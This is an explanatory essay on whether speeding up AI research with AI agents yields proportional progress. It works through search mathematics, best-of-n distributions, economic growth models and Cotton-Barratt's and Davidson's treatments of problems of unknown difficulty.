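# Whether faster AI research brings proportionally faster progress when outcomes are uncertain

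## What would it mean for a research speedup to pay off in proportion?

AI companies now hand much of the work of AI research to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own by operating a computer. Agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and conduct experiments. People still set the priorities and judge the results, according to *Technical primer*, a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Because better AI can do more research, and that research can produce better AI, some forecasters expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less, but others do not. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) thought it plausible that progress before 2030 would slow, hold its pace or accelerate dramatically.

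The question became practical in 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the pace of development at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had roughly doubled. If research work later speeds up tenfold and progress speeds up in proportion, new capabilities could arrive faster than anyone can test them or build safeguards, a danger AISI also raises.

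Suppose a worker becomes ten times faster. Adding up a long column of figures used to take ten hours and now takes one, so the gain is exactly proportional. The worker can also choose a number for a single spin of a roulette wheel in a tenth of the time, but on a fair wheel with 37 pockets that number still has a 1 in 37 chance of coming up, so the extra speed doesn't improve the bet.

The last job is to find a prize hidden in one of a thousand boxes. A worker with no clue where it is opens about 500 boxes on average. If each box takes a minute of hand work, working ten times faster cuts the average search from a little over eight hours to 50 minutes. But suppose half of that minute is spent waiting for a time lock. The faster worker then needs three seconds of hand work per box instead of 30, but still waits 30 seconds for the lock, so each box takes 33 seconds instead of 60 and the search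 is only 1.8 times faster. Better guessing would help even with the locks. A hunch that narrows the search to 100 boxes shortens it about tenfold, however slowly each box opens. Researchers call this kind of skill research taste, the ability to choose which ideas and experiments are worth trying.

Labour uplift is how many times more research work gets done per day because of AI, with other inputs held fixed. In the worker example, the equivalent is ten for every job. The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI capabilities or algorithms improve than they would without AI help. The equivalent is ten for the sum, one for the roulette bet, and 1.8 for the boxes with half-minute locks. Elasticity, which links the two, measures by how many percent an output rises when an input rises by 1%. An elasticity of one means proportional returns.

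Elasticity can change as speed rises. In the search with half-minute locks, it starts at 0.5 because hand work takes up half of the time. Once the worker is ten times faster, hand work takes only three seconds out of 33, and the elasticity falls to 0.09. So an elasticity measured on a small speedup can badly overstate the gain from a large one.

Labour uplift is also easy to overstate. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. But coding is only part of a researcher's job, as Kwa (2026) pointed out. His models imply only that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's total output, and some of his colleagues at METR dispute the models' assumptions. A survey by METR (2026) tried to separate "speed", the raw difference in how long tasks take, from "value". The two differ when people use AI to do extra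 tasks that it makes quick but that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do.

### How AI research is done

A project usually begins with an idea, such as a change to a model's architecture or a different mix of training data. A researcher or an agent writes the code, and the team trains small models with and without the change to compare them. Changes that hold up go into a large training run, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Coming up with ideas and writing code takes mostly thought, but experiments and training runs need chips and time. Experiment compute is the computing power used to test ideas, as opposed to training or serving the final model.

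Progress comes partly from bigger training runs and partly from better software. Forethought, a research organisation, counts architectures, training data, learning algorithms and the systems built around a trained model as software. To put hardware and software on one scale, researchers use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a method that reaches the same level with half the compute is twice as efficient. Using that method with three times the old training compute raises effective compute sixfold.

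### What "irreducible" uncertainty means

Researchers seldom know in advance which idea will work, and people often call this uncertainty irreducible. They can mean quite different things by it.

People who call an outcome uncertain sometimes mean that it depends on irreducible chance. On the standard reading of quantum mechanics, for example, no thought or prior measurement would reveal when a particular radioactive atom will decay. In AI research, they more often mean that only an experiment can reveal the outcome. Theory is rarely good enough to predict whether a training method that helps a small model will also help a large one, so researchers usually have to train the large model to find out. Faster thinking helps here only to the extent that experiments can keep up.

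They may also mean unknown difficulty, which is not knowing how much work a goal still needs, even when everyone agrees that it is reachable. The worker may not know whether the warehouse holds a thousand boxes or a million. This makes the finishing date uncertain, but it does not by itself reduce the benefit of speed. If hand work is the only limit on the search, a worker who is ten times faster finishes in a tenth of the time for any number of boxes.

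Whether uncertainty is "irreducible" also depends, implicitly, on the information and budget available. A roulette spin is chance to a gambler who bets before the ball moves, but someone who can time the ball and the wheel can partly predict the result using mechanics. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, so thought alone could settle the question in principle, but no computer can search the whole game. A company with enough chips can test whether a method works at full scale, while a university group with the same idea and theory may be unable to. A definition that fits these cases is uncertainty that further thinking about the information in hand cannot remove. An experiment could remove it in some cases but not others.

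### Where the claim of proportional returns comes from

The British statistician Irving John Good gave the argument its first well-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better ones, and Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

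That argument implies that each machine could design a better one, but not how much better. It is compatible with a long line of machines in which each improvement is smaller than the last. Good thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, but he offered no derivation. He also expected designers to find the right parameters by successive approximation, "using speculation, theory, and experiment", and the experiments would take time.

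The philosopher David Chalmers later isolated the step that carries the weight. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, called it the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Write G(x) for the intelligence of a system x, and G′(x) for the intelligence of the best system that x is able to build. For any two systems a and b in the line of descent, with a the more intelligent, the thesis requires

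G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

If people can build a machine δ times as intelligent as themselves, with δ above one, that machine can build another at least δ times as intelligent as itself. After n generations, intelligence has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ. With gains of 10% per generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. Chalmers also described how the thesis might fail. A 10% increase might yield only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then never rise more than about 21% above its starting point.

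Chalmers regarded diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, though he still found proportionality plausible. His evidence was that a relatively small difference in design ability separated Alan Turing from an average human, yet Turing designed a computer and the average human designed nothing important. This evidence seems weak because a ratio can't be calculated when one of the outputs is nothing, and because the example was chosen after Turing had succeeded, when it is hard to separate ability from timing and luck.

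Proportionality also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, a difficulty Chalmers himself raised. If the argument works on one scale, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. Effective compute avoids part of this problem, because halving the compute needed for a given result is a definite ratio. But a model with twice the effective compute is not necessarily twice as intelligent.

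Chalmers's conclusion also holds only "absent defeaters". He counted resource limitations among the defeaters, though he allowed that some of them could equally count as a lack of capacity. If a shortage of chips for experiments counts as a defeater, it can prevent an intelligence explosion even if the proportionality thesis is true. Much of the present disagreement is about this shortage, so defending the thesis alone is of limited use to a forecaster.

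As Chalmers insisted, speed needs to be treated separately from intelligence. In what he called a speed explosion, AI systems design the computers they run on, and each doubling of computer speed takes two years of work from the designers' perspective. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the infinite series adds up to four years. This calculation assumes that chip design consists entirely of thinking. If each round also includes a fixed delay, such as the months a factory needs to make the new chip, the total no longer converges. Speed can still keep doubling, but each doubling takes at least as long as the delay.

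In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, recast the problem as one of measuring the returns on cognitive reinvestment. These returns are the extra thinking ability that results when an AI uses its thinking to make minds larger, faster or better designed. He illustrated the idea with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron there gave rise to an average of k = 1.0006 new neutrons, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. If k had been below one, the neutron level would have levelled off. Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy.

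If k is below one, the result is what he called an intelligence fizzle. The argument for a fizzle is that most search spaces are exponentially vast and the easy finds go first, so w units of work return only log(w). Raising the work from 1,000 units to 10,000 then improves performance by a third. Reinvesting the gains adds almost nothing. Starting from w = 1,000 and using natural logarithms, successive rounds return 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915. If k is slightly above one, the result is a steady combustion, in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of an economy already growing exponentially. If k is far above one, the result is an explosion, and much of the paper is a defence of this outcome. Those who expect one point out that human scientists could never reinvest their discoveries in bigger or faster brains, whereas an AI could.

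Yudkowsky's k describes a feedback loop in which output becomes input, unlike an elasticity, which describes a single pass from input to output. Economists later replaced k with a measurable quantity, the returns to research effort (r), which indicates whether a fully automated research workforce grows fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

### What runs short when intelligence is plentiful

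In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked what intelligence needs alongside it. He borrowed the idea of marginal returns from economics, giving the example of an air force that has run out of planes and so gains little from more pilots. He listed five things that can hold back even a very intelligent system.

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells and animals develop at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to follow one another because each builds on the last.
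- Data may be lacking. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are intrinsically complex. In a chaotic system small errors compound exponentially, so an enormous increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
- People impose constraints, among them laws, the rules of clinical trials and plain habit.
- Physical laws set limits on such things as how densely a chip can hold transistors.

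Of these limits, only missing data and intrinsic complexity are forms of uncertainty. An experiment could supply the missing data. Intrinsic complexity, as in a chaotic system, is closer to chance that nothing can remove, although better measurements extend forecasts a little. The other limits would slow even a researcher who knew everything. For example, a company certain of the right design for its next model would still have to wait for the training run.

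Amodei expected most of these limits to loosen with time. Intelligent systems might help build a bigger particle accelerator, or find ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires a live animal. He was more guarded about AI research itself. He thought AI would probably help create more powerful AI, but less than readers might imagine, because intelligence has diminishing marginal returns.

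He was bolder about biology, and gave reasons that others can check. He argued that the rate of major discoveries could rise tenfold or more if there were many more talented researchers. A tiny number of scientists make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggested to him that they succeed through skill rather than random search. Many of the discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. That delay is good evidence that thought was the scarce input. The repeated success of a few scientists is harder to interpret, since a lucky early find can bring a scientist more money and staff, and so more attempts.

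## How much does faster search help when success depends on luck?

A gambler who keeps betting on one roulette number until it comes up will, on average, finish ten times sooner if the wheel spins ten times as often. Faster spins don't improve the odds for a gambler who can bet only once. Much research resembles the repeated bet, because a failed experiment usually uses up some time and money but leaves the researcher free to try another.

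Suppose each experiment has a 1% chance of success, regardless of earlier results. At one experiment a day, the average wait for a success is 100 days. At ten a day it is 10 days, so the gain is exactly proportional. The spread of waiting times shrinks too, with 37% of workers still waiting after 100 days at the slower pace but after only 10 days at the faster one. Mathematicians call this kind of search memoryless because past failures don't change the chance of success, so a worker who has already failed 50 times still needs another 100 experiments on average.

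With a fixed delay, progress speeds up by less than the search does. If the work also needs 30 days of preparation that can't be sped up, the slow worker takes 130 days on average and the fast one takes 40, a gain of only 3.25 times. Even if experiments were instant, the preparation would still take 30 days, so the gain can't exceed about 4.3 times.

The general formula comes from computer science. Truchet, Richoux and Codognet (2012), in *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms*, studied programs that make random choices and return a correct answer after an unpredictable time. They considered running n copies at once and stopping when one succeeds. If every run takes at least x₀, and the remaining time is memoryless with an average of 1/λ, then the speedup is

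(x₀ + 1/λ) / (x₀ + 1/(nλ)).

With no minimum run time, the speedup from n copies equals n. If there is a minimum time x₀, the speedup levels off at 1 + 1/(x₀λ) as n grows. The researchers used the run times of single copies to predict how fast many copies would solve three classic puzzles. Their predictions were very close for up to 100 processors and within about 20% for up to 256.

### Faster workers and more workers

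Running n copies of a worker differs from making one worker n times faster. A worker who does every step ten times faster, delays included, finishes any search in a tenth of the time. Ten ordinary workers searching independently finish when the first one succeeds. For a memoryless search with no delay, both arrangements take the same average time. But if a job always takes 100 days, ten workers attempting it separately still need 100 days.

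More workers can also do better than faster ones. Suppose half of all attempts succeed in a day and the other half take 1,000 days. One worker needs about 500 days on average, but ten working independently need just under two, because at least one of them almost always gets a quick attempt. A lone worker can get much of the same gain by abandoning every unfinished attempt after one day and starting again, which also takes two days on average.

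Real search times don't always follow the memoryless pattern. Truchet and colleagues found that the times for one of their puzzles fitted a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. *Using Sequential Runtime Distributions for the Parallel Speedup Prediction* (2024) notes that speedup proportional to the number of independent copies has been proved only for the memoryless case without a minimum time. It describes the gain in the lognormal case as bounded, which is strictly true only if there is some minimum time. Without one, the gain keeps growing, but more slowly than any fixed power of the number of copies.

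### When only the best result counts

Researchers often want the best result, not just any success. A team that tries 100 changes to a training method, for example, will keep only the best one. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of ideas for new products, treats each idea as a random draw, so the quality of the best idea depends on the number of ideas, their average quality and how widely their quality varies.

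To estimate how the best of n draws grows with n, let F̄(z) be the chance that a single draw exceeds z. About n × F̄(z) of the n draws will exceed z, so the best draw should lie near the level where F̄(z) = 1/n. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proved a precise version of this for any continuous distribution. It implies that after n draws, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1/n.

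The size of the best draw, by contrast, depends entirely on how quickly F̄ shrinks in the tail of the distribution. For an exponential distribution with an average of one, F̄(z) = e⁻ᶻ, so the best of n draws is about ln n. For a normal distribution, F̄(z) shrinks roughly like e^(−z²/2), so the best is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average. A Pareto distribution has a heavy tail, in which extremely large values are rare but not negligible. Its F̄(z) is z⁻ᵃ, so the best draw grows like n^(1/a), and a smaller a means a heavier tail.

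| Distribution | Best grows like | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (standard deviations above average) | √(2 ln n) | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Exponential (multiples of average) | ln n | 5.2 | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| Pareto with a = 2 (multiples of minimum) | √n | 18 | 56 | 177 |

The entries are expected values. Units differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row make sense. For the normal distribution, the square-root formula is somewhat too high at these sizes, giving 3.0 instead of 2.5 for 100 draws.

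Taking a hundred times as many draws multiplies the best result by about 1.5 for a normal distribution and by 10 for the Pareto distribution in the table. For a Pareto distribution, a 1% increase in draws raises the best result by 1/a percent, however many draws there have already been. Returns are therefore proportional only when a equals one, which makes the tail so heavy that the distribution has no finite average. For the normal distribution, a 1% increase raises the best result by about 0.14% at 100 draws, and by less as the number of draws grows.

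When the tail is thin, better draws can help more than extra ones. Going from 100 to 10,000 draws from a normal distribution raises the expected best by 1.3 standard deviations. Raising the average of the original 100 draws by the same amount, or making them 54% more variable, would have the same effect.

The choice of scale matters here, as it did for Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Suppose the compute that an idea saves is lognormally distributed, so that its natural logarithm follows a normal distribution, and that this logarithm has a standard deviation of one. As the number of ideas grows from 100 to 10,000, the best saving roughly doubles with each tenfold increase. The distribution therefore has a thin tail when savings are measured on a log scale and a fairly heavy one when they are measured directly in compute.

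### When each result guides the next

In a memoryless search, people learn nothing from a failed attempt, so the work is easy to divide among many of them. The work is harder to divide when each result guides the next attempt. Suppose an object lies in one of 1,024 places in a row, and a probe at any point reveals whether the object is to the left or the right. With one probe per round, searchers halve the possibilities each time and finish in 10 rounds. With 31 probes per round, they can cut the row into 32 parts, then cut the part that contains the object into 32, and finish in two rounds, while finishing in one round takes 1,023 probes.

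With 31 times as many workers, the search finishes in a fifth of the time, and with 1,023 times as many, it finishes in a tenth. Making p probes per round gives a speedup of about log₂(p + 1). A single worker who probes ten times as fast also finishes in a tenth of the time, and needs only ten probes in total.

The same difference appears when the aim is the best result and each result becomes the starting point for the next. Drawing 1,000 times from a normal distribution all at once yields an expected improvement of 3.2 standard deviations. Drawing in ten rounds of 100, with each round starting from the best result so far, yields about 25. This generously assumes that each find raises the whole distribution of later draws by its full size. If that holds, a team that works ten times as fast completes ten times as many rounds and gains in proportion, even with a thin tail. A team with ten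 times as many people, and rounds as long as before, increases its gain per round by only about 29%.

### Economic models of research as search

Economists have used these ideas to decide how many projects to fund and to explain long-run growth. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), RAND Corporation economist Richard Nelson examined whether the US Air Force should pay for several competing designs at once. He concluded that parallel projects are most attractive when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system.

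His 1961 paper worked through an example that Scherer (2011) re-examined in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. A prototype fighter aircraft costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and has a 40% chance of proving to be a good design. Finishing the aircraft takes another $50 million and 20 months if the design is good, and another $100 million and 50 months if it isn't. With one prototype, the finished aircraft takes 58 months and costs $90 million on average. Building two prototypes cuts the average time to 50.8 months. It also cuts the average cost to $88 million, because a good design is cheaper to finish. With five, the averages would be about 42 months and $104 million.

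Nelson's model concerns the timing of one project, not growth, and its distribution of ideas has only two values. The average time cannot fall below 40 months however many prototypes are built, so the largest possible speedup is 1.45 times. Scherer objected that Nelson had left out the option of building prototypes one after another and stopping at the first good one, which wastes less effort than parallel work but takes longer. With up to three prototypes in a row, the average cost falls to $80.4 million but the average time rises to 65.7 months.

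*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997) extends search to a whole economy. Researchers draw production techniques from fixed distributions, and producers use only the best technique found so far for each good. An earlier working paper, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994), shows that the i-th draw beats all earlier ones with probability 1/i. A hundred draws therefore produce about five records, and 10,000 produce only about ten. If a patent requires a record, research effort must grow exponentially to keep the number of patents per year constant.

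A constant rate of patenting produces steady exponential growth in productivity only if each new record improves on the last by the same percentage on average. Kortum proved that this requires the draws to follow a Pareto distribution. Productivity then grows at 1/a times the growth rate of the total number of draws, where a is the distribution's tail exponent.

Suppose that research effort in this model has long grown at a steady rate, and that AI suddenly multiplies it by ten, after which it grows at the old rate again. Productivity at first grows ten times as fast, so the gain is proportional. But past draws also accumulate faster, which makes new records harder to set. By the time research effort has doubled again, productivity is growing only 1.8 times as fast as before the speedup, and its growth eventually returns to the old rate. The speedup leaves productivity higher than it would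 otherwise have been by a factor of 10^(1/a). Kortum reported that econometric estimates of 1/a were generally below 0.1, which would make that rise less than 26%. Those estimates describe ordinary industrial research and need not apply to AI.

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) builds on the observation that new ideas often combine old ones. In its model, a combination either becomes useful knowledge or fails, and the chance of success depends on how much researchers spend on it. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example in which 1% of pairs work. A stock of 100 ideas forms 4,950 pairs, of which 49 prove useful. The resulting 149 ideas form 6,076 untested pairs, which add about 61 more. Growth looks modest for several rounds and then accelerates sharply, and by the sixth round there are 153 million new pairs to test. If each test cost $1 million, the entire US GDP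 of 2020 would pay for only 21 million tests.

From then on, the capacity to test ideas, not the supply of them, limits growth. *Endogenous Recombinant Growth* (Tsur and Zemel, 2006) restated the model in continuous time and showed that the expected cost of a useful idea settles at a constant when untested combinations are plentiful. The economy can then grow exponentially. Ten times the testing capacity gives ten times as many useful ideas, and none of these models is more favourable to proportional returns. This result assumes that the share of worthwhile combinations doesn't fall as people use up the obvious ones. Testing capacity also includes everything a test needs, not just a researcher's thinking.

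Jones combined Weitzman's recipes with Kortum's search for the best one. N ingredients, each of which can be included or left out, make 2ᴺ possible recipes. If N grows exponentially, the number of recipes grows fast enough to produce steady growth even when the distribution of recipe quality has a thin tail. The best recipe improves at the same percentage rate as N if quality is exponentially distributed, and at half that rate if it is normally distributed. Growth accelerates if the distribution is lognormal. If it is Gompertz, which has a thinner tail than the normal, the best recipe improves by a constant absolute amount each year.

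In this model, the benefit of a research speedup depends largely on whether it multiplies the number of recipes evaluated or the number of ingredients covered. Suppose recipe quality is exponentially distributed and researchers have evaluated every recipe from 100 ingredients. Evaluating ten times as many recipes is equivalent to adding only 3.3 ingredients, which improves the best recipe by about 3%. Covering ten times as many ingredients improves it tenfold. But nobody could test every recipe from 1,000 ingredients, because each extra ingredient doubles the number of recipes, and 266 ingredients already give about as many recipes as there are atoms in the observable universe.

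Jones replied that researchers may need to spend much time only on good ideas, just as chess grandmasters dismiss most lines of play at a glance. If so, the benefit of speed depends on judgement that uses almost no resources. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that if every evaluation used real resources, progress in Jones's model would slow, because those resources can grow only exponentially while the number of tries needed to beat the current best grows faster. For a normal distribution, beating a result one standard deviation above the average takes about six tries, but beating one five standard deviations above takes more than three million.

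Patent counts offer a test of whether the tail is heavy or thin. In Kortum's heavy-tailed model, each patent is a large improvement, so steady growth comes with a constant flow of patents. In Jones's thin-tailed model, improvements are small, so steady growth requires a rising flow. US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, as Kortum's model predicts, but 186,000 in 2019. Jones took the rise as support for thin tails. Changes in patent law weaken that evidence, although he also cited a measure of breakthrough patents that rose more than twentyfold over about a century.

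### The tail of ideas in AI research

No one has established how the value of ideas in AI research is distributed. The best evidence for a heavy tail comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which tested past improvements in training language models. Most of the innovations it tested gave small gains, which together saved less than tenfold in compute. Two changes accounted for 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of compute. One was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that processes text one step at a time, to the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The other was a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data.

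Two events are too few to determine the exponent, though. They might fit a = 1.5, where ten times as many ideas make the best one 4.6 times as good, or a = 3, where the factor is only 2.2. The 88% figure also relies on extrapolation. And because the gains from both changes grew with compute, an idea's place in the distribution depends on the scale of the test, so the most valuable idea of the decade might look ordinary in a small experiment.

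Evidence from other fields suggests a skewed distribution, but probably not an extreme one. Scherer reported that the most profitable tenth of innovations earned between 48% and 93% of all profits in the samples he studied. He also reported that payoffs in high technology were roughly lognormal. Profit depends on customers as well as technical merit, so it only loosely indicates how good the ideas were.

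A more direct approach is to generate many AI research ideas and run them all. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which language models proposed changes to training methods, wrote the code and received the results. On a task to improve a small model's accuracy at mathematics, the best of 50 ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised accuracy from 48.0% to 60.4%. When Claude could see earlier results and build on them, accuracy reached 69.4%, slightly above the best student's result in a Stanford course that had set the same problem.

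The other task was to train a small language model as quickly as possible. With an equal budget of up to 240 ideas from GPT-5, guided search did clearly better than independent draws. This agrees with the arithmetic of rounds, in which attempts guided by previous results are worth more than the same number of attempts made without them. But only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving with further rounds, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early. The best recipe from the search cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, whereas the best human solution took 2.1 minutes. So a much better solution existed, but hundreds of draws from these models, which newer ones have since overtaken, did not find it.

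Neither task reveals much about the tail. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so it can't show a heavy tail even if one exists. The levelling off could also be due to the limits of the models that proposed the ideas rather than a shortage of good ideas.

Si and colleagues also trained a model to propose ideas that scored well. Its average idea improved, but its best did not, because the model converged on a few simple changes that were easy to implement. When only the best result counts, this loss of variety can cancel the benefit of a higher average.

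The formulas for the best of n assume independent draws, but AI-generated ideas may not be independent. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared AI-generated ideas with human papers in the same research areas and found that the AI ideas scored 7.5% lower on its measure of breadth. That figure does not convert directly into a number of lost draws, but similarity can greatly reduce the benefit of drawing more. If every pair of draws from a normal distribution has a correlation of 0.5, the best of 10,000 is no better, on average, than the best of fewer than 200 independent draws. Using several different models may not help much, since the study found that their ideas often fell in overlapping regions of the same field.

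## What does a speedup buy when nobody knows how far away the goal is?

Researchers trying to build something new seldom know their odds, as the gambler at the wheel does, or the total amount of work, as the warehouse worker with a thousand boxes does. They often can't estimate how much work remains even to within a factor of ten.

Let D be the work that a goal still needs, measured in researcher-years, where one researcher-year is what an ordinary researcher does in a year. A team that does s researcher-years of work per year reaches the goal after

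T = D / s

years. As in the search for the prize, a tenfold speedup divides the wait by ten whatever the value of D, so it also divides the average wait, the median and any other percentile by ten. If the longest plausible wait was 10,000 times the shortest, it still is.

A speedup affects the chance of success by a fixed date differently. Suppose D, the number of researcher-years needed, has a log-uniform distribution from 1 to 10,000. Each tenfold range, such as 10 to 100, holds a quarter of the probability, so the chance that z researcher-years will be enough is log₁₀(z)/4.

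| Researcher-years of work per year | Median wait | Chance of success within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years | 25% |
| 10 | 10 years | 50% |
| 100 | 1 year | 75% |
| 1,000 | 5 weeks | 100% |
| 10,000 | 4 days | 100% |

Each tenfold speedup divides the median wait by ten but adds only 25 percentage points to the chance of success by a given date, and adds nothing once that date allows enough work for even the hardest case in the range. On a graph of the chance of success against the logarithm of time, a tenfold speedup shifts the curve left by one factor of ten, so the chance at a given date rises more where the curve is steeper. A wider range of possible difficulties makes the curve shallower. If D could lie anywhere across eight factors of ten instead of four, each tenfold speedup would add only 12.5 points.

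Two people can agree on the facts and still disagree about how much a speedup helps. One says that AI will bring a breakthrough ten times sooner, and the other replies that it only raises the chance of a breakthrough by 2030 from 25% to 50%. The change in probability matters more to a government that has to prepare by 2030, while the change in timing matters more to a company working out how long its money must last.

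Even the chance of success can rise almost in proportion to the speedup when the deadline is near. Suppose one researcher has worked for 100 years without success, which rules out the lower half of the range. The chance of success in the next year is 0.2% at the old pace and 2.1% at ten times that pace. Over the next 100 years, the chances are 15% and 52%, so the faster pace multiplies the chance by only about 3.5.

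Dividing the wait by ten also assumes that the pace would otherwise have stayed constant. If a field's total accumulated work was already growing by 10% a year, it would have grown tenfold in about 24 years anyway, so a tenfold speedup can't bring any goal forward by more than that. The speedup would cut the wait from seven years to one for a goal that needs as much further work as the field has already done, and from 72 years to 48 for a goal that needs a thousand times that much.

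### Why returns might be logarithmic

The Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for the log-uniform distribution in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). He had in mind one-off problems whose cost nobody could estimate even to an order of magnitude, such as building an economical fusion reactor. He contrasted them with giving every child a laptop, which is hard but easy to price. In his model, spending less than a threshold D achieves nothing, and reaching D solves the problem completely.

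Someone very unsure about D might put no more than about 30% of their probability in any one tenfold range. If their beliefs also vary smoothly and have a single peak, the curve on a logarithmic scale must be low and wide, so a flat box is a tolerable approximation. In his illustration, the box was seldom wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range. For a box that runs from x to y, the chance of success by the time total work reaches z is

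ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

Every doubling of total work adds the same amount to the chance of success, about 7.5 percentage points in the example above. When the total is z, one extra unit of work adds about 1/(z ln(y/x)), so it adds a tenth as much once the total is ten times larger.

The approximation fails when people know something about the limits of D. If the task includes a predictable chore that takes 1,000 units of work, doubling the effort from 400 to 800 units achieves nothing, but doubling it again may achieve a lot. If a slow but certain method would take 100,000 units, a speedup that brings it within the deadline makes success certain. The figures in the box also depend on the problem being solvable. Someone who thinks there is only a 60% chance of that should multiply every figure by 0.6.

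For a single problem, the logarithm describes what we believe beforehand, since the actual result jumps from failure to success at D. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, extended the claim to the actual results of whole fields. He assumed that a field contains many problems whose difficulties spread over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery is far more valuable than the rest. Under these assumptions, there are roughly as many problems between 10 and 100 units of difficulty as between 100 and 1,000. Solving the second group takes ten times as much effort as solving the first and yields roughly the same benefit.

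If a field's resources grow exponentially, the law of logarithmic returns predicts that its output will grow linearly. Cotton-Barratt cited new drug approvals in the United States, which had risen roughly linearly while spending grew exponentially, though he acknowledged that other causes might explain this. He expected returns to be better than logarithmic in a young field and worse in one that is nearly finished. The law also depends on the assumed mix of problems. As the title of *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* indicates, a heavy-tailed mix can make benefits grow as a power of resources instead.

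If results depend only on total work, a field that works ten times as fast as its former constant pace reaches every level of results in a tenth of the time. This is true for any shape of returns curve, including a logarithmic one. With logarithmic returns, though, the extra benefit by a given date grows slowly as the speedup increases.

### What past failure reveals

A long record of failure suggests that a problem is hard, but how hard? The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked a similar question about a long record of success. If people know only that the sun has risen every day so far, how confident should they be that it will rise tomorrow? His rule of succession assumes that each day is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and that every value of that chance from zero to one is initially equally likely.

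Applied to a project with n failures and no successes, the rule gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. The chance that the next m trials all fail is

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1).

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one success is therefore m/(n + m + 1). The table compares the results after 100 failures with those for a memoryless search with a known 1% chance per trial.

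| Further trials | Chance of success under Laplace's rule | Chance of success at a known 1% per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 10% |
| 100 | 50% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 99.996% |

The columns diverge because each new failure under Laplace's rule is evidence that the problem is harder than it seemed. A tenfold speedup that allows 100 further trials before a deadline instead of ten raises the chance of success more than fivefold, but going from 100 to 1,000 less than doubles it. The median wait is 101 further trials in every case, and a team working ten times as fast completes them in a tenth of the time.

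*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. If each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 counts as a failed trial, there had been 64 failures by 2020, and the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson thought this figure unreasonable because Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success. An observer using the rule in 1956 would have been 91% confident of AGI within ten years. Merely redefining a trial as a month instead of a year raises that to 99%.

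His remedy was to choose the chance of success on the first trial from experience with comparable projects. If that chance is 1/N, then after n failures the chance on the next trial is

1 / (N + n/v).

The number v sets how much each failure lowers the estimated chance of success, and Davidson mostly used v = 1. As v grows very large, failures stop affecting the estimate and the search becomes memoryless. To estimate the chance of success in the first year, he looked at ambitious technologies that serious scientific fields had tried to build, among other comparisons. His 11 examples of successful efforts took a median of 75 years. He considered all these comparisons weak, and settled on 1 in 300, with a plausible range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

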